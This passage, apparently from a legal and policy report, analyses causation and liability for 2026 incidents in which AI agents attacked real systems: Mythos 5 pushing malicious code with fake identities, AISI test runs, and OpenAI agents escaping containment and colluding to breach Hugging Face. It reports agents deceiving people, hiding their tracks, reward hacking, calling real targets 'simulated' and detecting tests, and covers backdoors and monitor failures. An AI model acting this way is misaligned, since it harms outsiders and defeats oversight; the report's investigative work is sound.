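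The experiment does not show that one sentence about scope in the original prompt would have prevented the attack, as a victim's lawyer might argue. The model published its package about 1,400 actions into the run, and three turns were enough to weaken the instruction's effect considerably. Anthropic later built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of them. The lack of a permitted solution may have pushed the model harder than the original exercise did, but the results still make it doubtful that a sentence in the prompt would have been enough. The 0 per cent result with the operator's note in the Opus 4.7 incident calls for the same caution, because a note that stops a model late in a run might not stop it if given at the start.

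### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, also had problems with Mythos 5. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran security challenges 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

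In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed the activity only because the agent triggered an alert by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour had begun.

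Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine out of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 per cent. That gives a rough rate for the behaviour without resampling, but the nine runs were not independent. One agent had left messages on GitHub, which hosted the project, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

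AISI had deliberately left the internet open, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted this deliberate access with the accidental connections at Anthropic and Meta. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Even without a rerun, it is clear that an agent without internet access could not have reached the maintainer, so AISI's decision to allow access was a but-for cause whatever was wrong with the model.

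The task was partly at fault too. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to think no permitted solution existed. But in other runs, agents went just as far even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. The faulty prompt may have made the behaviour more common, but it was not necessary.

In August AISI could not say how far the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's assessment. They restarted the model at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code. The model worked from a compaction summary of its earlier steps, which they edited to read as if the model had learned certain facts along the way. They first removed words such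 as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran the model 25 times for each number of clarifications, with another AI model simulating the replies from the tools.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 runs out of 25, a drop of 88 percentage points. Because the samples are small, the true rate could be as low as about 86 per cent without the section and anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent with it, but the difference is far too large to be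 chance. "Continued" also covers runs in which the model only prepared an attack, so it did not necessarily deliver malicious code every time.

Mistaken belief is a weak explanation for this pattern, because the model attacked even though it could state the truth about the maintainer when asked. Unclear authority fits a little better, since an explicit prohibition stopped the attack in most runs, but the model ignored it in three. One possible reason is that the prohibition appeared in a summary, which a model may treat as its own notes, whereas operators usually put such rules in the system prompt or the user's request.

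Asking the model about harm also changes a fact, because the question makes it think about harm, which it might not otherwise do. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is therefore not proof of indifference. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In the rest, the model may never have considered harm, which would be closer to inattention than to indifference. However, Mythos 5 rarely stopped in the package incident even after researchers had made it discuss the risk.

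The study also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for insisting that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. In about a third it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. An honestly confused model should make mistakes in both directions. But the researchers may have overlooked bad arguments that the maintainer was real, because that conclusion was true, so the count may exaggerate how one-sided the errors were.

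### How reruns can mislead

In most of these experiments an AI model simulated the outside world, because nobody could let the agent attack real people again. A model that writes "this is simulated" during such a rerun is therefore correct, even if the same words were false in the incident. A model that recognises the simulation may behave worse than it would in reality because nothing is at stake, or better if it suspects that the researchers are testing its conduct. In a separate set of simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned unprompted that its conduct might be under test in only 2 per cent of runs, but it correctly identified the test's purpose 45 per cent of the time when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues left one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, out of their main analysis because it recognised the simulation too often.

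The starting point also affects the result. A model restarted just before the harmful act may continue partly because it can see its earlier steps. The AISI study began after Mythos 5 had chosen the maintainer as a target, so its results concern why the model continued, not why it started. Restarting earlier avoids this problem, but most runs may then never reach the decision in question. In the bakery case, an expert might restart the agent once from the employee's request and once from just before the delete command. If the extra line about approval prevents the deletion only from the earlier point, the agent probably lost track of the rule rather than ignored it.

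AI models also graded the results. In the AISI study, the same model, Claude Opus 5, invented the tool replies and classified what the agents did. Comparing two versions cancels out a grader's general strictness, but changing a fact can also change what the agent writes. If the agent gives more convincing excuses in the unmodified version, the grader may overlook more harm there, just as persuasive reasoning misled the monitor in the package incident. Grading only the tool calls would reduce that risk, and people can check a sample by hand.

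A vendor may also rerun the bakery's transcript 100 times, see no deletion and announce that it cannot reproduce the fault. But if the agent deletes the records in one per cent of runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 runs will show no deletion. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. A one per cent failure rate would still be serious, because a vendor with thousands of customers could expect dozens of deletions if they all gave the agent the same task.

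## Comparing models and tracing the behaviour to training

An investigator can resample the same model after changing a fact in the transcript, or run other models in the same situation. If several models face the same task, tools and obstacles, and one does far more damage than the rest, the situation cannot fully explain the damage.

Anthropic made this comparison with its simulated capture-the-flag exercises, which had no permitted solution. An AI auditor simulated the surrounding internet. A run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82 per cent of 150 runs.

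The excess fraction expresses the gap between two models as a share of the harm:

Excess fraction = (rate of the model involved − rate of the comparator) / rate of the model involved

| Comparator | Runs with severe harm | Excess fraction for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 52% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 73% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 74% |
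| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 85% |

Mythos 5 would do severe harm in 82 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 5 in 12. Replacing Mythos 5 with Sonnet 5 would therefore have prevented the harm in at least 70 of those 82 runs, or 85 per cent.

This calculation matters for claims that a product's design was defective. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. A safer model could be that alternative, and the excess fraction indicates how likely it would have been to prevent the harm. Not every state requires the plaintiff to show an alternative. In California, once a plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

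### More likely than not

Courts already use such fractions in toxic-tort cases, where a drug or chemical may have caused an illness that also occurs without it. In 1995 an American federal appeals court considered claims that Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, had caused birth defects. Some babies have these defects anyway, so the court required evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk. If a drug exactly doubles the risk, half of the cases among exposed babies would have happened without it, so the excess fraction is 50 per cent.

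Mythos 5 is above that threshold against every comparator in the table, but only just against Opus 4.8. If Anthropic ran each model 150 times, the margin of error for the Opus 4.8 comparison is about 41 to 62 per cent, so a court could not be confident that the true figure is above half.

The excess fraction is also a minimum. Opus 4.8 avoided severe harm in 61 of 100 runs, so using it could have prevented up to 61 of the 82 harmful runs, or 74 per cent. Epidemiologists similarly object to the doubling rule because a chemical may contribute to some illnesses that would have occurred anyway.

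### Choosing the comparator

The developer and the victim will each want a different model used for comparison. Sonnet 5 best supports the victim's case, but it belongs to a cheaper and generally less capable line of models. The developer could argue that Sonnet 5 is no substitute for a customer who needs Mythos 5, and that a less capable model does less damage when it hacks. The second argument is not very strong here, since faking an identity takes little skill.

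Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are closer in ability, but they came later. A court normally asks what the developer could have done when it supplied the product, and a later model may depend on knowledge that nobody had then. American federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use improvements made after an injury to prove a defect, but they may allow them as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes that. Under the new European product liability rules, the later release of a better product does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

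It is also unclear how much safer the later models are. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in tests based on the AISI incident. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested. If they did detect it, their low rates of bad behaviour overstate the benefit of switching to them.

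Comparison with the older Opus models avoids the problem of hindsight, because Anthropic had already built them. They did much less harm in this exercise, with rates of 21 to 39 per cent, though they were also somewhat less capable.

A fairer comparison than any of these may be with a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic never released. Anthropic trained two versions, the first partly on a few early "alignment environments", training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. For the second version, Anthropic left these environments out, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and added a penalty for unnecessary questions.

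The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the environments a mistake, and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

Anthropic later resumed training a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training, using a wider range of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the new copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This supports the claim that a safer design was possible. But the new copy was trained on more of these environments than the rejected version, and the scale measures reasoning rather than attacks. A victim's expert would want to run the rejected version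 itself through the capture-the-flag exercise.

Even a result that favoured the victim would not settle the case. In a negligence claim, Anthropic could argue that its tests at the time gave little reason to prefer the first version. In a design claim, the court would weigh the lost usability against the reduced risk, and employees' preference for fewer interruptions may not count for much against break-ins.

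### From the simulation to a real incident

The Texas Supreme Court warned in 1997 that a doubled risk in a study is not enough by itself, and that plaintiffs must also show they resemble the people studied. Similarly, an AI incident must resemble the conditions of a test before the test's results can help explain it.

The auditor in Anthropic's exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the company expects higher rates than a fixed environment would produce. It also doesn't know how often ordinary users give a model an impossible task. If provocation multiplied every model's rate by the same amount, the excess fraction would stay the same, but it may affect some models more than others. Suppose that in ordinary use Mythos 5 did severe harm in 2 per cent of difficult tasks. The excess fraction would be 25 per cent if Opus 4.8 did so in 1.5 per cent of them, and 95 per cent if it did so in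 0.1 per cent.

The models' suspicion that they were in a simulation makes the problem worse. In 76 per cent of Mythos 5's severely harmful runs, it reasoned as if the whole environment were simulated. In the other 24 per cent, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after describing the environment as simulated. Nobody knows how often these models would reach the same conclusion on the real internet.

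The answer can also depend on the test. In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave the models ordinary coding tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 tried this in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 4.8 in 35 per cent and Opus 5 in 15 per cent. The excess fraction is 75 per cent against Opus 5 but 41 per cent against Opus 4.8, which is below the threshold. Sonnet 4.6 tried it in 70 per cent of runs, so by that comparison choosing Mythos 5 made the behaviour less frequent.

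Anthropic also compared models using the transcripts of the real incidents, restarting each model just before a harmful decision and letting it take one turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its malicious package, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77 per cent of the time, Opus 4.8 about 20 per cent, and Opus 5 never. But at the point where the research model had turned on its neighbours, Opus 5 went ahead nearly every time, and the much older Opus 4.6 only about 15 per cent of the time. One turn is a short test, and each model saw another model's earlier steps as if they were its own. Still, the results suggest that no model in the group was safest in every situation.

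The AISI incident allows a rough comparison of models on the live internet. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and, according to UK AISI, in one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. The excess fraction for Mythos 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol is 86 per cent, but it would fall to about 59 per cent if the accounts that one Mythos 5 agent left for others explained six of the nine runs. The clean record of the five models may also be partly luck, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models in their simulations.

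In the bakery's case, an expert could rebuild the Friday session with a mock storage system and run it with the office agent's model and the developer's previous model. If the current model deleted the records in 60 of 100 runs and the previous one in 24, the excess fraction would be 60 per cent. The expert should also check whether the previous model completed the housekeeping, because a model that deletes nothing because it cannot do the job is not a reasonable alternative. The court could have the parties agree on the test and the comparators in advance, so that neither side can pick a favourable result.

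### Looking for the cause in training

A comparison can show that the model made a difference, but not what the developer did to make it behave that way. A victim claiming negligence would like to point to a mistake in training.

Anthropic looked for a root cause but found no definitive one. It concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An automated classifier searched for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, reasoned its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's episodes early in this stage and 2.0 per cent late. In the largest group of flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. The rate should have risen if the rewards had directly encouraged such reasoning.

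The search also found the excuse that Mythos 5 used in the package incident. In about one in 4,000 of its training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes involved tasks on mock websites and applications, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model then fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords or reset other people's accounts. In one episode it paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

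The evidence that these episodes led to the incident is weak. The model was correct about the simulation in training and could have carried the habit over to the real internet, but the behaviour became less common as training went on. In the affected families of tasks, its rate late in training was about 0.14 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.21 per cent for Opus 5, yet Opus 5 did severe harm far less often in the capture-the-flag exercise. A low rate does not rule out training as a cause, however, because nobody knows how many such episodes a model needs to learn a habit.

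An experiment gives better evidence that flawed rewards can produce this kind of harm. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew a model could cheat on, or "reward hack". Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in their simulations. Afterwards, it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing its target as real. In Anthropic's simplified version of the Hugging Face intrusion, a variant of Opus 4.8 given this kind of training carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did.

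Toxic-tort lawyers distinguish general causation (whether a substance can cause an illness) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's illness). The experiment supports general causation, because the model changed after the researchers trained it on exploitable tasks. A stricter control would have given another copy the same amount of training on repaired tasks. The experiment provides little evidence about specific causation for Mythos 5, whose training was much less flawed and which did not attack the simulated Hugging Face.

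The variant also seemed well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader, and ordinary alignment audits hardly revealed the problem. These results help a developer answer a charge of careless testing, but not if it knew that its training tasks rewarded cheating.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

The most direct form of training-data attribution would be to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but nobody can afford to do this for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

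Influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training example and *q* is the output under investigation. *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and its gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. *H* is a matrix describing how the training loss curves as the weights change together. A high score means learning from *z* made *q* more likely, so removing *z* should make *q* less likely. For a large model, *H* is too big to calculate with, so researchers use approximations.

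Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether three of these approximations find the right examples. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full collection of texts and the other on the same collection without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it had probably learned it from those sentences, so a good method should rank them near the top.

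For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-ranked sentences were of the right kind. For words such as "himself", the best result with the largest model was 30 per cent, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35 per cent. Many of the other high-ranking sentences were indirectly relevant, but Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions may identify the wrong data and lead to "unwarranted blame". Their models were also tiny by current standards, and a tendency to override limits is harder to isolate than a single fact.

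Other research is divided on how far to trust such scores. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites findings that influence functions are unstable and inaccurate on larger networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which the scores poorly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. By contrast, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that a newer method agreed strongly with results from retrained models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that keyword search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

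For misalignment, tracing a general concept to training may work better than tracing a single output. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) did this in *Concept Influence* using directions in a model's activations that correspond to a concept. They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. The method performed about as well as ordinary influence functions, and simpler versions were more than ten times faster.

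When methods disagree, the parties can also choose between them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the risk that someone acting in bad faith will pick the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others. A court could ask the expert to disclose every method they tried, as it could with questions put to a model. It could also ask for a retraining test, in which the expert removes the suspicious examples from one copy of the training data and the same number of random examples from another, then compares the models trained on each. This is probably too expensive for a large model's whole training, but it may be practical if the suspicion concerns a short round of fine-tuning.

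### Developer's error or outsider's tampering

A model's bad tendency may come from somebody other than its developer. An outsider can plant examples in the training data, and an intruder or a careless vendor can change the weights after release.

An investigator can detect changes made to a model after release by comparing the weights that ran during the incident with a trusted copy. If the developer signed a digital fingerprint of the released file, checking the weights against it will reveal even one altered number. The investigator can then subtract one set of weights from the other to see where they differ, and run both copies on the same task to see whether the change affects the harmful behaviour. The comparison cannot reveal training data poisoned before release, because the trusted copy learned from that data too.

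A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger. Suppose the office agent deletes records whenever a file name contains a particular odd string, and otherwise follows the approval rule. An expert who suspects that string can test it by running the agent with and without it. An expert with no particular trigger in mind has to search through possible triggers or look for unusual patterns in the activations, and a failed search is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

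| Origin of the tendency | Weights against the signed release | Training data | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's flawed training | Match | Tasks that rewarded breaking rules | Similar failures in many situations |
| Data planted by an outsider | Match | A group of suspicious examples with a common source | Often depends on a trigger |
| Changes after release | Differ | Nothing relevant in the developer's data | The released version behaves differently |

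Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that weight comparison, backdoor checks and training-data attribution often give approximate results that are hard for outsiders to reproduce, and that attackers may design backdoors to evade inspection. Attackers can also create a backdoor with very little data. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents were enough in models of very different sizes, though the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish.

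Access to a model's weights and training data makes a large difference to the chance of success. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, four teams tried to discover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access found the goal, and the team without access did not. The experiment covered only one model with one goal, and all four teams knew there was something to find.

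If the weights differ from the signed release, the developer can argue that the model was sound when released, and the bakery should look at the vendor or an intruder. If they match, the tendency was already there at the time of sale. A product liability claim against the developer can go ahead even if an outsider planted the data, but a negligence claim would depend on whether the developer had screened its data with reasonable care. To distinguish planted data from a flawed reward, the bakery's expert would need the training records, including where each suspicious example came from and who added it.

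## Harms with several causes, and the case for strict liability

Even if a court traces a bad tendency to a model's training, it still has to ask who let the model act on that tendency. The best-documented example is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with each other, but they got both through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the server as a message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent,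 and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What each party controlled

At least six parties controlled something that the attack depended on.

| Party | What it controlled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The models, the tests, the isolation and the monitoring | Training rewarded some rule-breaking, and staff did not act fully on early warnings |
| Hugging Face | Its data-processing system and its alarms | Uploaded data could run code, and its security system rated an alarm too low |
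| JFrog, which makes Artifactory | The package server's code | The code had flaws that nobody knew about |
| Users of Hugging Face and other services | Their own access credentials | They had left them exposed on the internet |
| A customer of the cloud company Modal | A public application | It required no login, and agents used it as a base |
| ExploitGym's creators | The tasks | Some tasks were impossible |

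Being listed in this table does not make a party liable. JFrog may have written its code carefully, and Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that a victim's ability to stop an attack does not prove that it had a duty to do so.

The evidence against OpenAI is stronger because its staff had warnings. On 27 June an alarm led them to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server had failed, they found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

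### The week without a suspect

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but nobody knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Both possibilities imply a human attacker, so that week a reasonable investigator would probably have called the incident misuse.

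OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alarm about attacks on OpenAI's systems led to an investigation that found Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

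The announcement ruled out the human attacker but did not settle whether anyone had broken the law. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. In Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread out of control and whose creator was convicted. A reader replied that prosecutors could prove intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The reader is probably right, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter anyone's systems. If Hugging Face sued,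 negligence would be the more natural claim.

### Three accounts of what the agents were after

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions. It inferred this from about 17,600 actions it recovered. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents looking for solutions online.

METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by the wrong method. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer or access to its code, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did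 not check these classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made them, had taken part in the attack.

Lemieux and Abouzeid attribute a third account to OpenAI, "a failed metagame", in which most agents already had the right flag and were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. This overlaps with METR's finding that OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, which means that submitting the calculated flags would have been enough.

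METR's account seems the best supported. Many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to expect a genuine solution at Hugging Face. The disagreement might matter to a court deciding which precaution would have worked. If the agents were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, an accurate description of the scorer might have kept them away from Hugging Face, although they would still have cheated. The description would have done less to deter agents that were looking for solutions.

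None of the three accounts supports misuse, because no person wanted the break-in. Anthropic first suggested an honest mistake for Mythos 5, but that doesn't fit here either, since these agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR looked for such statements in only 10 to 30 transcripts, but it found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out.

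### Why "accident or misalignment" is a false choice

OpenAI's investigation found causes in both the setting and the model. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

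Suppose we could repeat the July tests with better containment, a better-behaved model, or both. The percentages here, which are invented, give the chance of an intrusion.

| | This model | A better-behaved model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty containment | 80% | 4% |
| Sound containment | 2% | 0.1% |

Sound containment would have prevented at least 97.5 per cent of intrusions with the same model, and a better model would have prevented at least 95 per cent with the same containment. The containment and the model both easily pass the but-for test, so a court that made the parties choose between "accident" and "misalignment" would be asking them to ignore a real cause.

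Some evidence supports the top row. In Anthropic's simplified version of the intrusion, none of the eight production models it tested carried out the attack, although that was a simulation. The two factors are hard to separate completely. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products. The same weights can therefore be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another.

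The two prevention figures add up to 192.5 per cent because either change would have prevented most of the same intrusions, so a court can't use them to divide the damages. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, produces shares that add up to 100 per cent. It starts from the safest combination, introduces the two faults in each possible order, and averages the increase in risk that each one causes. The bad model adds 1.9 percentage points if it comes first and 76 if it comes second, an average of 38.95. The faulty containment adds 3.9 or 78, an average of 40.95. The model's share of the increase is therefore about 49 per cent, and the containment's is about 51 per cent.

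The arithmetic treats both causes fairly but leaves out fault. The result would be the same whether the containment failed because of a flaw nobody could have found or because somebody ignored an alarm, and courts care a great deal about that difference.

### How courts divide the loss

In the Hugging Face case, the division between model and setting hardly affects who pays, because OpenAI was responsible for both. It matters more in the bakery's case, where the developer, the vendor and the accounting firm are separate companies.

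Most American states use comparative fault, in which the jury gives each party a percentage of the blame. Suppose the bakery lost $100,000 and the jury assigns 50 per cent to the developer, 30 to the vendor and 20 to the accounting firm. If the vendor is bankrupt, the amount the bakery can collect depends on the state. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the bakery collects $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the bakery can collect the full $100,000 from any solvent defendant, which then has to recover what it can from the others. Florida has largely abolished joint liability in negligence cases, which is why Tesla owed only a third of the compensatory damages in the *Benavides* case. The new European product liability rules allow a claimant to recover the full amount from any liable company.

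Shares of fault are different from the probabilities in the bakery's case, so a 40 per cent chance that misalignment caused the deletion does not make the developer 40 per cent at fault. The bakery has to persuade the jury that the developer's carelessness contributed to the deletion before the jury compares that carelessness with everyone else's.

A victim's own carelessness usually reduces the damages it can recover, and a few states still bar the claim entirely. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have responded to its alarm sooner. A human hacker would have had more trouble with that argument, because courts have traditionally not let people who cause harm on purpose blame the victim's carelessness. Attributing a harm to misuse rather than to misalignment or accident can therefore affect the amount of damages as well as who the defendant is.

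A jury cannot make the agent itself bear a share of the liability, because an agent is not a legal person and has no money. A California law that took effect in January 2026 rules out a related defense. Defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that they are not liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame other people.

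### Intervening acts and foreseeable misuse

A defendant may also argue that somebody else's later act broke the chain of causation. Courts generally reject this argument if the later act was one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced each other there and forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station was liable even though the teenagers had driven recklessly, because its contest encouraged such racing.

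OpenAI could blame the unknown flaws in JFrog's software or the people who left their credentials online. Its best argument would be that nobody could have predicted the particular route its agents took. But the agents had already broken through the same server once, so a court could easily find that a second escape was foreseeable in general terms.

Product liability law treats misuse similarly. Manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as someone standing on a chair. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore be considered the sole cause of the harm. Less extreme misuse by the injured person may still reduce the damages.

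The best-known case in which a chatbot's developer has used this defence is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him and that its design was defective. In its answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing his death and pleaded, among other defences, that he had misused the product. It cited terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or trying to get around its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer objected that the company was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

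OpenAI's terms of use may hurt its defence as much as they help it. A company has usually foreseen the conduct it forbids, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and that some users discussed suicide, so a breach of the terms is far from unforeseeable misuse. OpenAI has a better argument on causation, because it can point to ChatGPT's warnings and to other influences on the user. His parents can reply that a design that gives both warnings and encouragement is defective. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes the lawsuit as still in progress, and the fact that OpenAI has pleaded this defence does not show that a court would accept it.

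### How people assign blame

If these cases reach juries, ordinary intuitions about causes will matter. Carro and Lagnado tested these intuitions in five online studies, each with between 50 and 160 British and American participants. Participants read a short story in which money disappears after an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

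In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to make money and that the AI had decided by itself to do it by hacking. They rated how much each had caused the loss, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided.

| What the AI decided | Causal rating: user | Causal rating: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
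| Nothing: the user ordered the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first row is close to misuse and the other two are close to misalignment, so people seem to draw roughly the distinction that lawyers would want. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user and without the AI, but they blamed the user far more, so they were not relying on but-for causation alone.

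The third study reversed the roles, so the AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person obeyed. Participants still considered the person the greater cause. The fourth study added a developer that had either ignored worrying test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

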